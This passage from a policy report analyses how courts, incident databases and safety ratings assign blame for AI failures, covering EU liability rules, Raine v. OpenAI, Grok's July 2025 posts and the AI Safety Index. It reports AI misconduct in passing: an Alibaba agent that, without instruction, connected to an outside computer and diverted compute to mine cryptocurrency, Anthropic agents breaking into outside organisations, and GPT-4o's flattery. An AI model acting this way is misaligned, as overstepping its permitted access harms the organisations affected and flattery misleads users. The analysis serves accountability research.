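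A company can therefore use the defence only if the model's behaviour would have surprised everybody. It might have worked for a developer whose narrow fine-tuning produced a malicious model in 2024, but probably not after researchers published the effect in February 2025. OpenAI could not have used it for GPT-4o's flattery, because researchers had been measuring flattery in language models for years. Microsoft would have struggled to use it for Sydney's hostility, which test users in India had already reported.

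The Directive also makes it easier for outsiders to test a company's explanation. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, though the defendant may try to disprove this. If xAI faced a claim under the Directive over a future version of Grok, it would have a strong reason to produce the kind of code-change record that it kept private in July 2025.

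But the Directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, not companies or governments. They can claim for injury, including medically certified psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that they can't claim for money an AI agent has lost them. If the failures in this report happened again with products released after the deadline, most of the victims would struggle to use the Directive.

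| Failure | Obstacle to a claim under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Air Canada's wrong advice | The passenger lost only money |
| Bing's threats | A user would need a certified psychological injury, and being frightened or upset is not enough |
| GPT-4o's flattery | A user would have to link the flattery to an injury |
| Grok's sexualised images | The person in the picture would need a certified psychological injury |
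| The goblin habit | Nobody suffered any harm |
| The attack on Hugging Face | The victim was a company, and OpenAI had not released the model |

The European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill gaps in ordinary liability rules, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The break-ins of 2026 revived the argument. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing dispute over who should be responsible for AI agents that cause harm during testing, before any product exists. In October 2026, Britain's Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products under the country's strict liability rules. It expects to report in late 2027.

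### Raine v. OpenAI and shortened tests

In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o before a rival Google product. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that the boy had misused ChatGPT in ways the company could not have foreseen.

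The allegation about testing could be damaging under the Hand formula, which normally requires a claimant to persuade a court that a test was worth its cost. A company that planned a test and then dropped it to meet a launch date had already judged the test worthwhile. It would need to show that it had found a better way to check the same thing, or that the full programme had been excessive.

But a shortened test is only a breach, and the parents would also have to show that it caused the harm. That depends on what the missing weeks would have tested. Long conversations with testers posing as distressed teenagers might have helped their son, but checking whether GPT-4o would help someone build a weapon would not have. The flattering update of April 2025 can't have been the cause, because he died about two weeks before OpenAI released it.

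AB 316 doesn't rule out OpenAI's misuse argument, because OpenAI is claiming to be surprised by the user rather than by the model. Whether the argument is convincing again depends on how broadly the events are described. OpenAI may not have expected this boy's particular conversations, but it did expect people to talk to ChatGPT about suicide, since by April 2025 it was testing the model's answers to such questions before each release. The dispute then has little to do with surprise and is about whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough.

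Similar suits have raised the question of who else should pay. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional companions, after her son's death. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, filed in Texas in December 2024, families also sued Google as a provider of the technology. Yao uses the facts alleged in these suits to describe a companion that drifts toward encouraging self-harm. Because nothing the user asked for leads to that result, Yao would make the developer strictly liable for failing to build in a check.

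### What no test could find

Developers have a serious objection to rules like these, which is that a company that tests its model conscientiously may still have to pay for behaviour no one could have predicted. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the underlying problem in 2004. As Krook (2026) summarises it in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects because they control what they make. A machine that acts in ways its maker can't foresee is partly outside that control, so society must either ban it or accept a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is responsible for what it does.

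The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told California's legislators that AB 316 would lead to a flood of lawsuits and discourage investment. That was an exaggeration, because the bill did not change the burden of proof, but it is a fairer criticism of strict liability. A large company can absorb an unexpected judgment, while a small one might go bankrupt or never release a useful product.

A third option, which Matthias leaves out, is to make the company pay for the harm without blaming it. In the invented update, for example, the chance of a fault after the testers' warning is 15%, so the expected loss from launching without the check is $1.5 million. The check lowers the chance to 3% and the expected loss to $300,000.

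| Rule | Company's expected cost if it runs the $1 million check | Company's expected cost if it skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Strict liability | $1.3 million | $1.5 million |

Running the check is cheaper for the company than skipping it under both rules, so strict liability doesn't force it to take unreasonable precautions. The rules differ over who bears the remaining $300,000, the cost of a fault that no test could find. Under negligence the victims bear it, and under strict liability the company does. The company earns money from the product and can spread the cost through its prices or insurance, which some insurers already offer for AI. An injured user usually can't do either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament who put the point more bluntly: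 "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

The charger is an imperfect comparison because engineers know how chargers fail. Strict liability can't encourage a company to run a test that nobody has thought of, so for faults that only such a test would reveal, its main benefit is compensation. Insurers will also find these faults hard to price. EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument when they kept the defence for undiscoverable defects, so even the strictest of these rules usually spares a company if nobody in the field could have discovered the defect.

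Negligence has its own drawback because it can discourage companies from investigating their models. A warning can create a duty, as the testers' complaint did in the example, so a company that investigates closely will collect evidence against itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an AI's autonomy as a shield that hides what the people behind it could foresee, and a company strengthens that shield by not investigating. Courts can hold the company to what a competent developer would have known, but the claimant then has to prove what a test would have found even though nobody ran it. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it investigated, so it has a strong reason to investigate.

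## How incident records and safety ratings assign cause

A court can spend weeks deciding who caused a chatbot's failure, but the people who compile incident databases and safety ratings usually fill in a form based on a few news reports. Other people then count these entries as statistics.

### Three ways to record a cause

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures, drawn mostly from news articles. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents one of the database's classification schemes, the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which is designed for reports with little technical detail. Annotators start with the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the news. They then use earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer first how the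 developer built the system and then what went wrong with it. They attach a supporting passage and a confidence level to each label. The database defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed to the incident and a "potential" failure as one that probably did.

Much of this is expert guesswork. In the first 41 incidents, annotators marked 51% of their labels as only potential. That figure includes labels for goals, so the share for causes was presumably higher. Annotators recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, so they didn't have to choose a single cause. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that they worked as machine-learning engineers and hoped to add other perspectives.

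The second scheme comes from MIT's AI Risk Repository and has three fields: Entity (AI, human or other), Intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and Timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). *The AI risk repository* (2024) reports that the team applied it to 1,725 risks discussed in other documents, coding 1,480 and leaving 136 uncoded for lack of information.

The AI Incident Database now applies the same fields to real incidents. Its *MIT* page defines Entity as who or what the source presents as the main cause. Of the 988 coded incidents, 699 are coded "AI", 281 "human" and only 8 "other". News reports seldom establish a cause so clearly, so some of these codes must be more definite than the evidence supports.

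Ezell and colleagues sort the factors behind an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They don't look for a main cause, and an investigator can put the same factor under two headings if that helps to find a remedy. Investigators test the headings as hypotheses against logs, whereas annotators at the AI Incident Database have to reach their conclusions from press coverage.

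### Coding Grok's July 2025 posts

The AI Incident Database lists the posts in which Grok praised Hitler as *Incident 1146*, with 34 news reports. Software assigned the entry MIT codes, but it has no GMF labels, so the GMF and Ezell codings here are unofficial.

| Scheme | Cause of the posts |
|---|---|
| GMF | Known: no effective filter for hate speech. Potential: retired instructions in the prompt, a change in training, provocation by users |
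| MIT | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| Ezell and colleagues | System: the retired instructions, the code that delivered them, perhaps training data. Context: hostile threads. Cognitive: choosing to continue a thread's tone |

The MIT coding seems to clear xAI of blame because of how it defines cause. It counts a risk as caused by AI when a system generates harmful content, and as caused by humans when, for example, people choose poor training data. Grok generated the posts and people at xAI wrote the instructions, so both descriptions fit, but the field takes only one. This also affects the totals. The 71% of incidents attributed to AI may mostly reflect how often the system itself produced the harmful output, rather than how often failures surprised their developers.

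"Unintentional" is right for the praise of Hitler, which nobody at xAI had an obvious reason to want. But xAI did want Grok to make politically incorrect claims, so an entry about its political tilt that same week should be coded "intentional". The code depends on how the annotator describes the event, much as foreseeability does in a negligence case. The timing code adds almost nothing here, since 97% of the coded incidents are post-deployment. It would be more useful for the attack on Hugging Face, which counts as pre-deployment because the MIT team defined deployment as use by end users rather than just developers.

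Under GMF, the label depends on how far the annotator trusts xAI. An annotator who accepts the company's ablations would move the retired instructions from "potential" to "known", but one who wants an outside test would not. The label records how sure the annotator is, but only the optional comments would show that the evidence comes from the company under investigation.

Ezell and colleagues' framework keeps the most information. It separates the offending text from the code update that delivered it, which helps because the two need different remedies. Its weakness is that it has no separate heading for management. HFACS, the aviation system it draws on, has four levels, including organisational influences and unsafe supervision. xAI's failure to prevent unreviewed changes after February and May belongs at those levels. Without them, an investigator can record how Grok came to praise Hitler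 but has no obvious place to record that xAI had already had two similar incidents.

A fault tree is a diagram that shows how causes combine, starting with an accident and working backwards through the combinations of events that could have produced it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites Mylius (2024), who built fault trees for AI incidents by having language models infer candidate causes from reports. For Grok, three conditions had to hold together: the bad instructions reached the model, the model was prone to act on them, and no filter stopped the result. If xAI's account is right, removing any one of these conditions would have prevented most of the posts. Both people and the AI contributed, since people supplied the instructions, training made the model prone to follow them, and the lack of an effective filter was a gap in the product. But a tree inferred only from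 news reports is limited to what the reporters knew, so it may look more authoritative than it is.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that has no field for cause, but its entries still assign one in the text. The entry *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls*, an AI-generated summary of former employees' criticism, states as fact their allegation that a "lax approach" led Grok to make over a million sexualised images. It then describes the event as "malfunction or misuse", which leaves open whether the system or its users were at fault.

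### What the AI Safety Index counts

Safety ratings compare companies, so a judgement about an incident can affect a company's grade. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged.

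This edition added an indicator called Major Safety Incidents & Response to the domain on current harms. It covers publicly reported incidents that caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. It doesn't distinguish a company's decisions from model behavior it didn't expect, and its list of incidents mixes very different failures.

- Meta's entry cites court filings which allege that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved letting minors use romantic chatbots. If true, that was a decision. Meta called the portrayal inaccurate.
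- Alibaba's entry describes an agent that, without instruction, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught it, not the research team. That was a surprise.
- Mistral's entry concerns hackers who stole its source code, which has nothing to do with how a model behaves.
- xAI's entry covers the sexualised images of real people. It omits the posts about Hitler, although xAI had apologised for them.

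In their comments, the reviewers drew some of the distinctions that the indicator lacks. They said Alibaba had "properly addressed" its agent's behaviour, but criticised xAI for the "mass generation" of child abuse material. For OpenAI, they pointed to the Raine family's allegation that the company had removed safeguards over time, which would be a company choice. In the separate domain on existential safety, one reviewer said that suicides linked to chatbots are arguably cases of alignment working "too well", through sycophancy. That causal claim is contestable, since OpenAI's own rules prohibited sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

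Nobody outside the panel can tell how much any of this affected a grade, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and reviewers choose their own weights. If they weighted everything equally, the incident indicator would make up a ninth of one domain and a fifty-fourth of the overall grade. Going from the worst possible incident record to a perfect one would then raise the overall grade by 0.08 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. xAI's F for current harms suggests that reviewers gave the images more weight than that, although the domain's several benchmarks may also have contributed to the grade.

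In the Index, the companies object to the accusations, not the grades. Google said that Character.AI, whose chatbot featured in several lawsuits, is a separate company that managed its own models. In another case, Google said Gemini had told the user it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. X blamed users for the images. The companies attributed the harm to another company, the victim's circumstances or their customers. The entries print these answers beside the accusations, with no ruling on which is right.

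The Index's grades also depend on when people find out about an incident. Its evidence cutoff was June 3, 2026, and Anthropic received the highest grade for current harms, a B-. By the cutoff, Anthropic's agents had begun breaking into outside organisations, but Anthropic didn't look for the intrusions until July. The reviewers could not have known about them, so the grade is not evidence that the company had a clean record that spring.

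### When candour supplies the evidence

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Companies control most of what they disclose, and the institute has to assume that their official reports are true. This gives companies an incentive to disclose less, because a detailed post-mortem provides evidence to critics, while saying little can leave the cause "unknown".

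OpenAI's account of May 2, 2025 and xAI's of July 11 differ greatly in the evidence they provide. OpenAI's is several times as long, but the difference in content matters more.

| | OpenAI on GPT-4o | xAI on Grok |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Several changes to training, in general terms | A code update, with three offending lines quoted |
| Testing | Each kind of test, and the lack of one for sycophancy | General testing, but not whether anyone tested this update |
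| Warnings | Testers felt the model was slightly off | None mentioned |
| Decision to release | OpenAI overruled its testers | Not explained |
| Rate of bad answers | Not given | Not given |

xAI was more precise about the immediate cause, so its statement is the more useful one for causal attribution. OpenAI explained what its staff knew and who overruled whom, which is what a critic needs to judge responsibility. The strongest criticism of OpenAI, that it launched the update over its testers' doubts, comes from OpenAI itself. A critic of xAI has to argue from the earlier failures in February and May.

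Press coverage can widen the gap. *xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic and violent posts* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that xAI blamed a 16-hour system update that made Grok mirror posts on X. That summary is fair to what xAI said, but an annotator who saw only that sentence would record the cause as a software fault and some hostile users, and would miss the line telling Grok not to fear causing offence.

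Silence doesn't always help a company. OpenAI came second in the Index, while xAI came seventh and didn't answer the institute's survey, though it had for every earlier edition. But Grok posts in public, so researchers could count its images without xAI's help. It would be much harder to catch a silent company whose chatbot misbehaves in private conversations. Detailed accounts can also be selective, as the dispute over what OpenAI's testers had noticed suggests, so graders shouldn't assume that a long account is an honest one.

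### Correcting for silence

A safety rating depends heavily on how the grader treats missing information. In an invented example, a grader scores two companies from 0 to 4 on control, foreseeability, warnings, testing and response. Both behaved identically and deserve 2, 1, 1, 1 and 3, an average of 1.6. One published everything, but the other published nothing, so the grader can establish only its foreseeability and response scores.

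| How the grader treats the three blanks | Open company | Silent company |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Scores each as 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Scores each as 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Publishes the possible range | 1.6 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

Leaving blanks out gives the silent company a higher score for the same conduct. With these numbers, silence no longer raises the score once a blank counts for less than about 1.33, the average of the three hidden answers.

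Giving blanks a low score also leads companies with good answers to publish them. The companies that stay silent are then worse as a group, which justifies an even lower score for silence. Economists call this unravelling. It only works if outsiders can check the answers, because otherwise a company with bad facts can make up good ones.

This is harsh on companies with legitimate reasons for saying little, such as a pending lawsuit. The range in the last row is fairer because it shows uncertainty without inventing a fact, but readers who want to rank companies will probably ignore it. One compromise is to publish the range but grade the company near the bottom of it unless it gives a reason or lets an auditor see the records in confidence. The EU's new liability rules treat a refusal to disclose evidence similarly.

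The Index's reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information when they graded governance. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. An explicit rule for missing information would at least make reviewers treat it the same way.

Graders could also mark conduct and candour separately. The Index partly does this with a separate indicator, under information sharing, for a company's record of reporting serious incidents, so an open company can recover there some of what it loses on current harms. A stricter version would judge conduct only on kinds of evidence available for every company, such as users' transcripts, outside tests and published warnings, and count a post-mortem only towards candour. This would be fairer, but excluding the best evidence is a serious drawback. For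 GPT-4o, graders would have had to ignore the overruled testers until journalists reported on them months later.

It is better to keep the evidence and record where it came from. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and labels their causal role and type of disclosure, allowing for missing information. Somebody suffered actual harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 records where a generative system acted. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share describes their collection and not the risk of using agents, because incidents in the wild usually involve real harm, while researchers' disclosures usually only demonstrate possible harm. Counts of known causes need the same caution. If OpenAI publishes more post-mortems than its rivals, a database will contain more known causes for OpenAI, and a careless reader will mistake them for more faults.

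The simplest correction is to ask every company the same questions after a serious incident: what changed and when, which tests staff ran, who had raised concerns, and how often the failure occurred. The institute already sends companies a survey that asks, among other things, whether they can withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. Asking about particular incidents would reveal more, but the last survey was voluntary, and only five of the nine companies answered it.

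### Reporting to European regulators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the authorities, as Ezell and colleagues explain. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Its third draft committed signatories to reporting the chain of events behind an incident, "as far as it is reconstructable", together with a root cause analysis.

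Finding the root cause demands much more than choosing between "AI" and "human", because it requires explaining why the immediate cause was able to occur. For Grok's July posts, "a code update restored old instructions" would be a cause but not a root cause. The company would also have to explain why nothing compared the new prompt with the approved one. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, however, the EU had not said how a company should carry out a root cause analysis or what information it should use, so a developer could stop at the first cause that suited it.

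The phrase "as far as it is reconstructable" is reasonable, since nobody can report what they can't find out, but it also benefits companies that keep poor records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a change log for every version and store activity logs for longer when agents do risky work.

Reporting privately to a regulator also reduces the penalty for candour, because a company can admit that it ignored a tester without telling the press. But these reports don't improve incident databases or safety ratings unless regulators publish what they learn. Regulators could publish a category code for the cause of each incident and note whether anyone outside the company had checked it.

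A reporting duty based on harm will still miss some of the clearest evidence about causes. The OECD defines an incident by its results, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights or damage to property. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models caused none of these, so nobody would have had to report it, even though OpenAI had traced it to a particular reward signal.
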